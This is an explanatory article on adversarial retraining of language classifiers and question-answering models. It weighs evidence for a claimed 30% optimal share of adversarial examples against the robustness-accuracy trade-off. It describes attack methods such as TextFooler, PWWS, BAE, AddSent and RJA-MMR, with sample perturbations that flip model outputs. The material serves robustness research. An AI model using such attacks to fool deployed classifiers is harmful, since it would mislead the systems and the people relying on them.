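# How the share of adversarial examples in training data affects a language model's accuracy and robustness

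## What adversarial retraining is and how the share is counted

Adversarial retraining is a method for making a language model harder to fool. Researchers alter inputs until the model gets them wrong, label the altered inputs with the correct answers, add them to the original training data and train the model again. An adversarial example is an altered input that changes the model's answer but would not change a person's. Unaltered inputs are called clean examples.

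Researchers have not agreed on how many adversarial examples to add. Several studies report that a modest share slightly improves accuracy on ordinary text and that a larger share lowers it, and one of them puts the turning point at 30%. These results are hard to compare because papers count the share in different ways, and because raising it usually changes something else about the training data.

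### Two tasks and two kinds of attack

Most of the experiments use one of two tasks. One is text classification, in which a model reads a piece of text and returns a label from a short list, such as positive or negative for a film review. The usual classifier is BERT, a language model that Google trained on general text and released in 2018. Researchers train it further on labelled examples of their task.

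An extractive question-answering model takes a passage and a question and marks the part of the passage that answers the question. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) introduced the standard dataset for this task, with 107,785 questions that crowdworkers wrote about 536 Wikipedia articles. One question about a passage on rain and snow is "What causes precipitation to fall?", and the answer is "gravity". Two scores measure accuracy. Exact match is the percentage of answers identical to a reference answer, ignoring punctuation and articles. F1 gives partial credit for overlapping words. If the reference is "movement of the monsoon trough" and the model marks only "monsoon trough", exact match is zero but F1 is 67%, because every marked word is correct and half of the reference words, not counting "the", are present.

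A word-substitution attack swaps words for near-synonyms until the model's answer changes. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) presents one such attack, TextFooler. In the review sentence "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality," TextFooler replaced "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully", and this changed the classifier's label. TextFooler finds the most influential words by deleting each word in turn and measuring how far the model's confidence drops. It then replaces those words with their nearest neighbours in a set of word vectors built to capture synonyms.

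Three other word-level attacks recur in the retraining literature. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019) introduces PWWS, which takes synonyms from the lexical database WordNet. It orders the swaps by how much each word matters to the model's prediction and how much its best synonym changes that prediction. Sometimes a single swap is enough, as when replacing "funny" with "laughable" in a film review changed the model's classification from confidently positive to negative. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) uses BERT itself to propose replacements for the most vulnerable words. *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) blanks out a word, or adds a blank beside it, and uses BERT to fill the blank. The source of the replacements affects how natural the result sounds. For the sentence "Our server was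 great and we had perfect service", TextFooler produced a "tremendous" server and "we assumed faultless services", while BAE produced a "decent" server and "outstanding service".

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, used a different kind of attack on question-answering models. They added a distracting sentence to the end of the passage without changing the existing text. In one example, the question was which quarterback was 38 years old in Super Bowl XXXIII, and BiDAF, a reading-comprehension network from 2016, correctly answered John Elway. After Jia and Liang appended "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV", it answered Jeff Dean.

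Their procedure, AddSent, builds such sentences in four steps:

1. Change the question, with antonyms for nouns and adjectives and similar names and numbers for the real ones. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes a question about NBC and foreign distribution, so that a sentence built from it cannot answer the original.
2. Pick a fake answer of the same type as the true one, here "Central Park", from a list covering 26 types.
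3. Join the two into a statement with about 50 hand-written rules: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Have crowdworkers correct the grammar and throw out unsuitable sentences, then use whichever remaining sentence does the model most harm.

AddSent cut the average F1 of sixteen published models from 75.4% to 36.4%. Jia and Liang point out that this weakness is the opposite of the one synonym swaps expose. A classifier that changes its label because of the word "fully" is too sensitive to a change that does not matter, while a model that answers "Jeff Dean" misses a change that does. Retraining on one kind of example therefore may not help with the other.

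### The retraining procedure

In its simplest form the procedure runs as follows:

1. Train the model on the clean training data.
2. Run an attack on the training inputs. The test inputs stay out of it, since they have to be new to the model at the final measurement.
3. Keep the alterations that turned a right answer into a wrong one, and give each the label of the input it came from.
4. Add these examples to the training data.
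5. Train the model again on the enlarged set, either from scratch or from where the earlier training stopped.

Jin and colleagues adversarially retrained BERT on short film reviews. They collected the training reviews that TextFooler had altered to fool the model, added them to the training set with their original labels, and trained BERT from scratch. When they attacked the new model, it classified 18.7% of reviews correctly, up from 11.5%, and TextFooler had to change 21.0% of the words instead of 16.7%. They call the experiment preliminary, and they report neither the number of added examples nor the new model's accuracy on clean reviews. A rough guess is that adversarial examples made up 43% of the enlarged training set. This assumes that the attack worked as well on the training reviews as on the test reviews, where it changed the model's answer from right to wrong for about three quarters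 of all inputs.

Jia and Liang simplified step 3 because running all of AddSent on the training set would have been too expensive. They left out the crowdworkers and generated one raw distracting sentence for each training question, without checking whether it fooled a model. The examples were therefore adversarial only by design, and BiDAF may have answered some of them correctly before retraining. About half of the resulting training set consisted of these altered examples. Retraining lowered BiDAF's F1 on clean questions only slightly, from 75.8% to 75.1%, and raised its F1 under AddSent from 34.8% to 70.4%. However, little of that improvement remained on a variant of AddSent that used different fake answers and put the distracting sentence at the start of the passage.

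Both teams generated their examples once, before the second round of training. The alternative is to regenerate them during training, so that they target the current model rather than an earlier version whose mistakes it may already have unlearned. In image recognition, researchers do this before each model update, because they can calculate each altered image quickly. Text attacks are too slow for that because they query the model many times for each example. In *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, Yoo and Qi (2021) found that TextFooler took 17,268 seconds to process 1,000 film reviews. At that speed, one pass through their 20,000 training reviews would take four days.

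As a compromise, they regenerate the adversarial examples once per epoch, or full pass through the training data. They also wrote a faster attack, A2T, which takes about a third of TextFooler's time. They train for one epoch on clean data and then for three on a mixture, shuffling the inputs and attacking a new selection before each of the three. The share in such a run describes a single epoch, so over three epochs the model can see up to three times as many different adversarial examples as the share suggests. This makes the share hard to compare with one from a study that generated its examples once.

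### Measuring accuracy and robustness

Clean accuracy is the percentage of unaltered test inputs that the model answers correctly. For question answering, researchers use exact match or F1 instead. After-attack accuracy is the percentage of all test inputs that the model still answers correctly after an attack has tried to alter them. Inputs that the model got wrong before the attack also count as wrong. Researchers either run the attack on the retrained model or reuse adversarial examples made earlier against another model, and the two tests can give very different results.

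Attack success rate looks only at the inputs the model first answered correctly, and gives the percentage of them that the attack turns into errors. It follows from the other two:

attack success rate = 1 − (after-attack accuracy ÷ clean accuracy)

BERT's clean accuracy on the film reviews was 86.0% and its after-attack accuracy was 11.5%, so TextFooler's success rate was 86.6%. Papers define this rate differently. Jin and colleagues describe it as wrong predictions divided by all adversarial examples, which seems to include inputs the model had already got wrong, but their figures fit the formula above. On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, one model's accuracy fell from 84.3% to 3.5%, and they report a success rate of 95.8%, which matches the formula. Yoo and Qi divide successful attacks by total attacks, but it is unclear whether they count an input that was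 wrong from the start as an attack.

Attack success rate can be misleading when retraining has also changed clean accuracy. Suppose a model scores 90% on clean inputs and 45% under attack, and after retraining it scores 80% and 44%. The success rate has dropped from 50% to 45%, which looks like a gain in robustness, even though the retrained model answers fewer inputs correctly in both conditions. Reporting after-attack accuracy next to clean accuracy shows both declines.

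### Share and loss weight

The share is the number of adversarial examples divided by the number of all training examples, clean and adversarial. Adding 3,000 adversarial examples to 10,000 clean ones gives a share of 3,000 ÷ 13,000, or 23%. Many papers would report this as 30% because they divide by the clean examples alone. With 10,000 clean examples, a 30% share requires about 4,286 adversarial ones. If g is the number of adversarial examples divided by the number of clean ones, the share is g ÷ (1 + g). The two figures are close when g is small, but the gap widens as g grows. In papers that report g, "100% adversarial data" means one adversarial example for every clean one, which is a share of 50%.

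Yoo and Qi use g, the ratio of adversarial to clean examples. Their default of 20% is a share of 17%, and their highest setting, 100%, is nominally a share of 50%. The actual share may well have been lower, because their algorithm skips inputs on which the attack fails and stops after one pass through the training set. Their attack, A2T, succeeded on 42.9% of test reviews against an ordinarily trained BERT. At that success rate, the share can reach at most 30%, whatever the setting, and this limit falls as the model becomes harder to fool.

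Some papers do not make clear which count they use. In *Deceiving Question-Answering Models*, Li, Ni and colleagues (2024) retrained T5, a Google model that writes out its answers, on SQuAD with 0 to 40% adversarial examples, and put the turning point at 30%. They first describe these figures as proportions added to the raw training set, which suggests a percentage of the clean data, and then as the percentage of the training data that consists of adversarial examples, which is the share. SQuAD has 87,600 training questions, so 30% means 26,280 adversarial examples if counted against the clean data and about 37,500 if counted as a share. If Li and colleagues counted against the clean data, their turning point is a share of 23%, and their largest setting, 40%, is a share of just under 30%.

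Researchers can also control the influence of adversarial examples without changing their number. Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a measure of how far its predictions are from the correct labels. With the average loss on clean examples and the average loss on adversarial examples kept apart, the objective is

total loss = (1 − r) × clean loss + r × adversarial loss

where r is the loss weight, between 0 and 1. When all examples go into one pile and each counts equally, the average over the pile has exactly this form, with r equal to the share. So a share of 23% and a loss weight of 0.23 are the same objective, provided the clean and adversarial examples are the same in both cases.

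The share and r differ when examples are weighted unequally. If each of the 3,000 adversarial examples counts three and a third times as much as a clean one, together they weigh as much as the 10,000 clean examples, so r is 0.5 while the share is still 23%. Training on 10,000 different adversarial examples with r at 0.5 would use the same formula, but with only 3,000 texts providing half the training signal, the model can more easily memorise them. A higher loss weight can give adversarial examples the same influence as a larger share would, but it doesn't add variety.

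### Three ways to reach the same share

An experimenter comparing shares of 10%, 30% and 50% has to decide what to hold constant. Appending keeps all the clean data and adds adversarial examples. Replacing keeps the total size constant and swaps clean examples for adversarial ones. Cutting keeps a fixed pool of adversarial examples and removes clean data until the adversarial examples make up the intended share. The table shows the resulting training sets, with 10,000 clean examples for appending, 10,000 examples in total for replacing and 3,000 adversarial examples for cutting.

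| Design | Share | Clean | Adversarial | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appending | 10% | 10,000 | 1,111 | 11,111 |
| Appending | 30% | 10,000 | 4,286 | 14,286 |
| Appending | 50% | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Replacing | 10% | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Replacing | 30% | 7,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| Replacing | 50% | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Cutting | 10% | 27,000 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| Cutting | 30% | 7,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 |
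| Cutting | 50% | 3,000 | 3,000 | 6,000 |

When adversarial examples are appended to the clean data, a larger share means a larger training set and more updates per epoch. If clean accuracy rises, the extra training may be the reason, and other added text might have raised it as much. Yoo and Qi controlled for this by also training models on roughly the same number of ordinary paraphrases, such as reviews machine-translated into German and back. A fall in clean accuracy is easier to interpret because appending removes no clean examples.

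Replacing keeps the amount of training constant but removes a clean example for every adversarial one added. At a share of 50%, the model has lost half its clean data, which could lower accuracy by itself. Training another model on only the remaining 5,000 clean examples would test this. Cutting makes the problem worse, because raising the share from 10% to 50% shrinks the clean data to a ninth of its size and the whole training set to a fifth. Clean accuracy would probably fall as a result even if the adversarial examples were harmless.

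The choice of design matters because it can help distinguish between four competing explanations for the reported pattern of a small gain followed by a loss. The first is that adversarial examples add useful variety in moderate numbers but distort the training data in large ones, so the best share lies somewhere in between. The second is that gains in robustness always reduce accuracy. The third is that many adversarial examples are faulty, because the alteration changed the correct answer but the old label was kept. The fourth is that the models are too small and clean data is too scarce. If scarce clean data alone were the cause, the loss should appear under replacing and cutting and largely disappear under appending. Faulty labels would cause harm under all three designs.

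## The view that a moderate share works best

On this view, the first adversarial examples added to a training set correct real mistakes, while later ones mostly adapt the model to odd text. Accuracy on ordinary text should therefore peak at a share between zero and half.

An item from the news dataset AG News shows how both effects could arise. Each item in the dataset is labeled world, sports, business, or science and technology. This one, labeled science and technology, reports that Sprint is talking to Qualcomm about a network that would deliver live television to mobile phones. *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack* (2020) introduces CLARE, an attack that uses a language model to replace, insert and merge words. CLARE changed "live television" to "cable television" and "the chipmaker" to "Qualcomm", and a BERT classifier then labeled the item business. Adding this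 version to the training data with its correct label correctly teaches the classifier that mentioning cable television does not turn a technology story into a business story.

TextFooler fooled the classifier with a version in which the chipmaker "is consolidation to doing viva television". A few sentences like that may do no harm, and may even teach the classifier not to depend on single words. But if they make up nearly half of the training data, much of the classifier's training is on a kind of English that the test set does not contain.

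### How the experiment developed

The studies that put the turning point near 30% all come from Wei Liu's research group at the University of Technology Sydney. The group built up the experiment over several papers, each mainly about a new attack.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Bigram and Unigram Based Text Attack via Adaptive Monotonic Heuristic Search*, introduced BU-MHS, an attack that replaces two-word phrases as well as single words, for example "Olympic Games" with "Olympiad". They added 500, 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 adversarial examples to the AG News training set, retrained a small convolutional network and averaged its clean accuracy over five runs. They repeated the design with a revised attack in a longer paper, *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Text Attacks* (2021), and report that accuracy rose gradually as they added more examples, without starting to fall. They call this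 a gain in robustness, although they measured it on clean text.

In the first of these papers, Yang and colleagues also attacked the retrained network. The success rate fell from 82.0% to 73.4% for PWWS and from 91.8% to 77.4% for BU-MHS. BU-MHS also needed an average of 7.7 substitutions per text, up from 4.3. Yang and colleagues do not give the number of added examples for this test, but if it was within their range, a very small share was enough to make the network noticeably harder to fool.

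The group's next attack was Fraud's Bargain Attack, which inserts and removes words as well as replacing them. Ni (2024), in *Unmasking Vulnerabilities*, a doctoral thesis written under Liu's supervision, describes the method in full. This time the group added between 1,000 and 6,000 adversarial examples to SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, and retrained a small classifier called TextCNN. In the text, the group reports that examples from Fraud's Bargain Attack gave higher clean accuracy than the same number from any other attack compared, but does not mention a peak in accuracy.

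These counts correspond to very different shares. AG News has 127,600 items, 120,000 of them in the standard training set. SST-2 has two versions, one with 6,920 whole sentences for training and one with 67,349 sentences and phrases.

| Attack | Training set | Clean examples | Added examples | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BU-MHS | AG News | 120,000 | 500 | 0.4% |
| BU-MHS | AG News | 120,000 | 2,000 | 1.6% |
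| Fraud's Bargain Attack | SST-2, sentences only | 6,920 | 1,000 | 12.6% |
| Fraud's Bargain Attack | SST-2, sentences only | 6,920 | 6,000 | 46.4% |
| Fraud's Bargain Attack | SST-2, with phrases | 67,349 | 1,000 | 1.5% |
| Fraud's Bargain Attack | SST-2, with phrases | 67,349 | 6,000 | 8.2% |

The group probably used the smaller, sentence-only version of SST-2, because it reports a dataset size of 9,613, which is that version's total including test data. If so, the share reached 30% when about 3,000 examples had been added, in the middle of the range. If 30% were a general turning point, there should have been a peak there.

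Ni, Sun and Liu (2024) used percentages instead of counts. Their paper, *Reversible Jump Attack to Textual Classifiers with Modification Reduction*, introduces an attack called RJA-MMR. The attack first randomly samples how many words to change, which ones, and their replacements, favouring candidates that mislead the classifier and stay close to the original meaning. It then tries to restore original words while keeping the classifier's answer wrong. Changing "wonderful" to "lovely" in the phrase "made a wonderful new friend" lowered a classifier's confidence in the correct emotion to below 1%.

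Ni and colleagues retrained a BERT classifier and a TextCNN on data with different proportions of RJA-MMR examples. They report that clean accuracy rose gradually as the proportion increased to roughly 30%, and that too much adversarial data lowered it. They then attacked models retrained with 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40% adversarial examples. The attack success rate fell by more than 10% for BERT and by 5% for TextCNN.

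Li and colleagues, whose paper shares two authors with the RJA-MMR paper, applied the same design to question answering. Their attack, QA-Attack, scores each word of a passage by the attention the model gives it and by how much deleting it changes the answer. It then replaces the highest-scoring words, normally five, with suggestions from BERT. For the retraining experiment, they used examples from QA-Attack and four older attacks, again at shares of 0 to 40%. T5's performance on clean SQuAD questions improved slightly when the share was below 30% and declined when it was higher.

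### The case for a peak between none and half

These results fit a single curve when arranged by share. Clean accuracy rises slightly when adversarial examples are 1 or 2% of the data, keeps rising until about 30%, and is lower at 40%. The pattern also appears in two quite different tasks, with models from a small classifier to T5.

In two experiments from outside the group, performance on clean data fell when the adversarial share was near half. About half of the training data in Jia and Liang's experiment was adversarial, and F1 on clean questions fell by 0.7 points. *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack* reports a similar result for AG News. The experimenters attacked the training items with CLARE and added the results to the full training set. The share was presumably between 44% and 50%, depending on whether they kept only the successful attacks. BERT's clean accuracy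 fell from 95.0% to 94.8%, and TextCNN's from 91.2% to 90.7%. If a small share raises accuracy and a share near half lowers it, the best share must lie in between.

The same CLARE experiment also shows why the best share is unlikely to be constant. The experimenters repeated it with a random tenth of the training data and the adversarial examples made from that tenth, so the share stayed about the same. BERT's accuracy stayed at 92.5%, and TextCNN's rose from 83.6% to 85.6%. A share near half was therefore slightly harmful with 120,000 clean examples but harmless or helpful with 12,000. Ni and colleagues conclude that researchers have to find the right amount by experiment, and Li and colleagues say the same of the best ratio.

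### Clean accuracy turns, but robustness does not

Li and colleagues found a turning point only on clean questions. When they attacked the retrained T5 models, F1 kept rising as the adversarial share of the training data increased from 0 to 40%, whichever of the five attacks had supplied the training examples. F1 had a lot of room to rise, since T5 scored only 4.7% under QA-Attack before retraining, compared with 88.9% on clean SQuAD questions.

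Ni and colleagues give only the overall fall in attack success for their classifiers, so it is unclear whether robustness was still improving at 40%. The fall is modest. On SST-2, their BERT classifier had a clean accuracy of 91%, and RJA-MMR succeeded 98.7% of the time, which left an after-attack accuracy of about 1%. If retraining lowered the success rate by 10 points and clean accuracy stayed about the same, after-attack accuracy rose to about 10%. For TextCNN, a similar calculation gives a rise from under 1% to about 5%, so both retrained models would still fail on most attacked inputs.

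If robustness is still rising where clean accuracy peaks, 30% is the best share only for someone who expects no attacks at all. Suppose that a proportion w of the inputs will come from an attacker. The accuracy to expect at share s is then

expected accuracy(s) = (1 − w) × clean accuracy(s) + w × after-attack accuracy(s)

Raising the share of adversarial examples slightly above the level that maximizes clean accuracy barely lowers accuracy on clean inputs and still raises it on attacked ones. Expected accuracy therefore keeps rising beyond that level whenever attackers supply any of the inputs (w > 0). The best share depends on how quickly clean accuracy falls and after-attack accuracy rises. For example, if moving from 30% to 40% lowered clean accuracy by 0.3 points and raised after-attack accuracy by 3 points, the move would increase expected accuracy once attackers supplied more than 9%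 of the inputs. These figures are invented, because both papers present their retraining curves only as graphs and don't give the values in the text.

The calculation also assumes that the attacker uses the attack the researchers tested, but a model may do much worse against a held-out attack.

### Problems with the 30% figure

Neither team prints the values behind its curves, so readers cannot tell from the text whether "slightly" means a tenth of a point or a whole point. The measurements are also widely spaced, at 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40%, so a curve that is highest at 30% could actually peak anywhere between 20% and 40%, and only the 40% measurement shows a decline. Ni and colleagues also do not say whether their 30% is relative to the clean data or to the whole training set. If it is relative to the clean data, adversarial examples make up 23% of the training set.

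It is also unclear which dataset Ni and colleagues used. They write that they generated the adversarial examples from AG News training items, but in the caption of their accuracy graph they give the test set as SST-2. The two statements cannot both be right, because a classifier trained to sort news into four topics cannot label film reviews as positive or negative. Ni repeats both statements in the thesis without resolving the contradiction.

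The attack's running time suggests that Ni and colleagues more likely used SST-2 than AG News. They report that RJA-MMR needs 56 seconds per example against BERT on a dataset of texts about as short as those in SST-2. At that speed, a single machine would need two or three days to make enough examples for the 40% setting from the 6,920 SST-2 sentences. With all of AG News, it would need one to two months, and probably longer because the texts are twice as long. They may have used several machines or only part of AG News, whose size their table of datasets gives as 12,700 items, a tenth of the figure in their text. The choice of dataset matters because the CLARE results suggest that the effect of a given share depends on how much clean data there is.

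Ni and colleagues present their conclusion as agreeing with two earlier papers, but neither is good evidence for a peak. In the BU-MHS paper, the share never exceeded 1.6%, which is far too low to reveal a peak near 30%. The other is a 2019 paper by Robin Jia and colleagues on defences against word substitution. *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack* cites it for a slight drop in accuracy after adversarial training, which is consistent with a peak at a lower share but does not demonstrate one. Li and colleagues say that their finding agrees with "previous attacking methods", without naming any.

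This leaves two sweeps in which a moderate share worked best, the one with RJA-MMR and the one with QA-Attack, and both come from the same group. Researchers who share code and habits can also share mistakes, so the second sweep adds less support than an independent one would, though this is no reason to think the results are wrong.

### Could the peak be chance?

A model's measured accuracy depends partly on which items happen to be in the test set. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error:

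standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the accuracy and n is the number of test items. For an accuracy of 90% on 1,000 items, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 1,000), or 0.95 percentage points. The next table gives the standard error for the models in the two sweeps, assuming the researchers used the full standard test sets. For SQuAD, the figure is an upper limit because F1 gives partial credit, so it varies less than a right-or-wrong score.

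| Model and test set | Test items | Score before retraining | Standard error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SST-2 | 1,821 | 91% | 0.67 |
| TextCNN, SST-2 | 1,821 | 83% | 0.88 |
| BERT, AG News | 7,600 | 94% | 0.27 |
| TextCNN, AG News | 7,600 | 90% | 0.34 |
| T5, SQuAD | 10,570 | 88.9% | at most 0.31 |

These figures somewhat understate the precision of comparing two models on the same test items, because the models will agree on most items and only the disagreements affect the difference in accuracy. Suppose that on 1,000 items the retrained model corrects 33 of the old model's errors and makes 28 new ones, raising accuracy by half a percentage point. The standard error of that difference is roughly the square root of 61 (the number of disagreements), divided by 1,000, or 0.78 points, so the gain could easily be due to chance.

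Training adds a second source of noise. Two runs on identical data usually end with slightly different accuracies, because the order of the examples and some of the starting weights are random. Researchers can average this out by repeating the training, as Yang and colleagues did with five runs. If accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of half a point, a half-point gain would need eight runs at each share to be twice its standard error. Neither Ni and colleagues nor Li and colleagues mention repeated runs in describing their sweeps. Only a larger test set reduces the uncertainty from the test items, because every run is tested on the same ones.

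Noise could produce a peak at a moderate share. If the share had no effect and the five accuracies differed only by chance, the highest would fall at 10, 20 or 30% in three cases out of five. A steady climb from 0 to 30% followed by a drop at 40% is much less likely, because only 4 of the 120 possible orders of five results have that form, or one in 30. If both classifiers' accuracy really rises at every step up to 30%, as the word "gradually" suggests, chance is a poor explanation for the rise.

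The evidence for the decline is weaker. If accuracy were actually flat between 30% and 40%, a single comparison would still show a drop half the time, and BERT, TextCNN and T5 would all show a drop about one time in eight. Jia and Liang and the CLARE paper both reported small losses when about half the training data was adversarial, which makes a real decline more plausible but does not show that it starts at 30%.

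Both teams added their adversarial examples to the existing data, so even a real rise could come from the extra text rather than its adversarial nature. Li and colleagues compared several attacks at the same percentages, and Yang and colleagues compared BU-MHS with PWWS at the same counts. Those comparisons can show that one attack produces better training examples than another, but neither team included a control with ordinary paraphrases, as Yoo and Qi did.

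## The view that robustness is always paid for in accuracy

On this view, a model becomes robust only by losing accuracy on ordinary inputs. As the share of adversarial examples rises from zero, clean accuracy falls and after-attack accuracy climbs, so no single share maximizes both. The small gains in clean accuracy that Ni and colleagues and Li and colleagues report at shares below 30% would then have to come from something other than robustness.

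### The evidence from image models

The idea comes from image recognition. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained Inception v3, a Google image classifier, on ImageNet photographs in batches of 32. In each batch they replaced k photographs with adversarial versions made against the current network. The attack shifted each pixel slightly in the direction that made the network's least likely label more probable. They then tested the network on 50,000 other photographs, with pixel shifts of 2 to 16 on a scale of 0 to 255.

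| k | Share | Loss weight | Clean accuracy | Accuracy, shift of 2 | Accuracy, shift of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 78.2% | 31.5% | 29.7% |
| 4 | 12.5% | 0.04 | 78.3% | 71.7% | 65.8% |
| 8 | 25% | 0.09 | 78.1% | 73.2% | 70.5% |
| 16 | 50% | 0.23 | 77.6% | 73.8% | 75.4% |
| 24 | 75% | 0.47 | 77.1% | 73.0% | 76.0% |
| 32 | 100% | 1 | 76.3% | 73.4% | 75.8% |

The loss weight is lower than the share because Kurakin and colleagues counted the error on an adversarial image 0.3 times as much as the error on a clean one. The table is based on the assumption that they kept this factor throughout.

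Putting four adversarial images in each batch more than doubled accuracy under the weakest attack, from 31.5% to 71.7%, while clean accuracy went from 78.2% to 78.3%. The gain in clean accuracy amounts to 50 photographs out of 50,000, less than the standard error of 0.18 points. The loss of 1.9 points with 32 adversarial images per batch is about ten standard errors, too large to be noise. Raising the share above half added almost no robustness and lowered clean accuracy by up to another 1% according to Kurakin and colleagues, or 1.3 points according to their table, so they settled on half. Their results show a clear loss of clean accuracy at shares of half and above, but no measurable loss at a quarter or below.

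However, the retrained network was robust to only a narrow range of attacks. When an attack changed the pixels in many small steps, the network classified only 1.5% of images correctly at the largest shift, compared with 0.7% for an ordinary network. Kurakin and colleagues also trained on images from such attacks, but this significantly lowered accuracy on clean images and did not make the network robust.

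In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) did achieve robustness against a multi-step attack, but with a larger drop in clean accuracy. They trained models on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With pixel shifts of up to 4, clean accuracy was 92.2% after training on clean images, 88.3% after training on half clean and half adversarial images, and 86.5% after training on adversarial images alone. Accuracy under attack was 0.1%, 55.6% and 57.8%, in the same order. Training on half adversarial images therefore lowered clean accuracy by 3.9 points, compared with 0.6 in the ImageNet experiment.

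Even this paper contains an exception. On handwritten digits, with the weakest of the attacks that limit the change to each pixel, training on an equal mix of clean and adversarial images gave both the best clean accuracy (99.43%, against 99.31% without adversarial images) and the best accuracy after attack. The clean gain is only 12 digits out of 10,000, so it may be chance, but clean accuracy did not fall.

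### A task in which the price is unavoidable

Tsipras and colleagues also constructed a task in which no amount of data would remove the trade-off. Each input has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and two kinds of feature:

- one strong feature, which equals y with probability p and −y otherwise;
- d weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is very small.

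With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature is almost useless because its noise is more than 30 times its signal. But averaging all 10,000 weak features reduces the noise to 0.01, a third of the signal, so the sign of the average matches the label more than 99% of the time, compared with 95% for the strong feature alone.

Suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to 2η, here 0.06. This is far too small a change to turn the strong feature from +1 into −1, but it can move the mean of every weak feature from ηy to −ηy, so that together they point to the wrong label. The accuracy of a classifier that relies on the weak features then falls from above 99% to below 1%, while that of a classifier that uses only the strong feature stays at 95%.

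Tsipras and colleagues prove that no classifier can combine the advantages of both. If its clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, then

after-attack accuracy ≤ δ × p ÷ (1 − p)

With p = 0.95 the multiplier is 19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy therefore has at most 19% after-attack accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%.

The proof concerns inputs where the strong feature and the weak ones disagree. Without an attack, these make up 5% of all inputs, and the weak features are right. Under attack, they make up 95%, and the strong feature is right. The inputs look the same in both cases, so a classifier has to treat them alike. To keep its clean errors to 1%, it can follow the strong feature on at most a fifth of them. Under attack, it is then right on at most a fifth of 95% of inputs, which is 19%. If it made some of its permitted errors on other inputs instead, its accuracy under attack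 would be even lower.

Text contains weak evidence too. Reviewers who liked a film might use one of two synonyms slightly more often than reviewers who did not, and a classifier becomes more accurate by adding up hundreds of these hints. If an attacker can swap the synonyms, a robust classifier has to ignore the hints. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, considered the crudest way to do this, treating all interchangeable words as one word. Because near-synonyms form chains, this would have merged 19,122 of the 50,000 words in their vocabulary into one, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

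Still, accuracy and robustness are not opposites by definition. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the error under attack into two parts:

error under attack = clean error + boundary error

A model's error under attack is the sum of its clean error, the share of inputs it misclassifies without an attack, and its boundary error, the share it classifies correctly without an attack but misclassifies under one. Under the TextFooler attack, BERT's error was 88.5%, with 14.0% clean error and 74.5% boundary error. Reducing clean error therefore improves robustness unless boundary error grows by at least as much.

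### What follows from the training objective

A weaker form of the trade-off follows from the objective itself. Write it as (1 − r)C + rA, with C for the clean loss and A for the adversarial loss. Take two loss weights, r₁ and a larger one r₂, and suppose that training finds the lowest possible total for each. The model trained at r₁ has losses C₁ and A₁, and the model trained at r₂ has losses C₂ and A₂. Since each model is the best possible at its own weight, the other cannot do better there:

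(1 − r₁)C₁ + r₁A₁ ≤ (1 − r₁)C₂ + r₁A₂

(1 − r₂)C₂ + r₂A₂ ≤ (1 − r₂)C₁ + r₂A₁

Adding the two inequalities, collecting terms and dividing by r₂ − r₁ gives

A₂ − A₁ ≤ C₂ − C₁

Raising the weight r can never lower the clean loss C or raise the adversarial loss A. If C₂ were below C₁, then by the last line above, the adversarial loss would have fallen at least as far. The model trained at r₂ would then have lower losses of both kinds, making it the better choice at r₁ too, which contradicts the first inequality. If the adversarial loss had risen, the clean loss would have risen as well, and the model trained at r₁ would have been the better choice at r₂, which contradicts the second inequality.

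This holds for any kind of model and any data, but it does not show that C has to rise. If one model had the lowest possible loss on both clean and adversarial examples, it would be the best choice at every weight, and robustness would not reduce accuracy. No such model exists in the two-feature task.

When adversarial training does reduce clean accuracy, the first small share of adversarial examples usually reduces it very little. For example, a model might have a single adjustable number x, a clean loss of x² and an adversarial loss of (1 − x)². If r is the adversarial share of the training data, the weighted total loss is lowest at x = r, which makes the clean loss r² and the adversarial loss (1 − r)². Raising r from 0 to 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the clean loss, because that loss is nearly flat around its minimum, and takes 0.19 off the adversarial loss. Raising r from 0.9 to 1 adds 0.19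 to the clean loss and takes only 0.01 off the adversarial loss. The ImageNet results follow the same pattern. The first four adversarial images per batch brought most of the robustness with no measurable loss of accuracy, while the last sixteen lowered accuracy by 1.3 points and added almost no robustness.

If clean accuracy does rise at a small share of adversarial examples, the training objective cannot be the reason. One possible reason is that the training data is finite. The inequalities apply to the examples in the training set, and a model that fits those slightly less closely may do better on new text. Kurakin and colleagues use this to explain why earlier experiments on small image collections found gains in clean accuracy and their own did not.

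Another is imperfect optimisation. Training normally stops after a few epochs, well before it reaches the lowest total loss. Appending adversarial examples adds more updates, which may bring the model closer to the lowest loss on clean examples.

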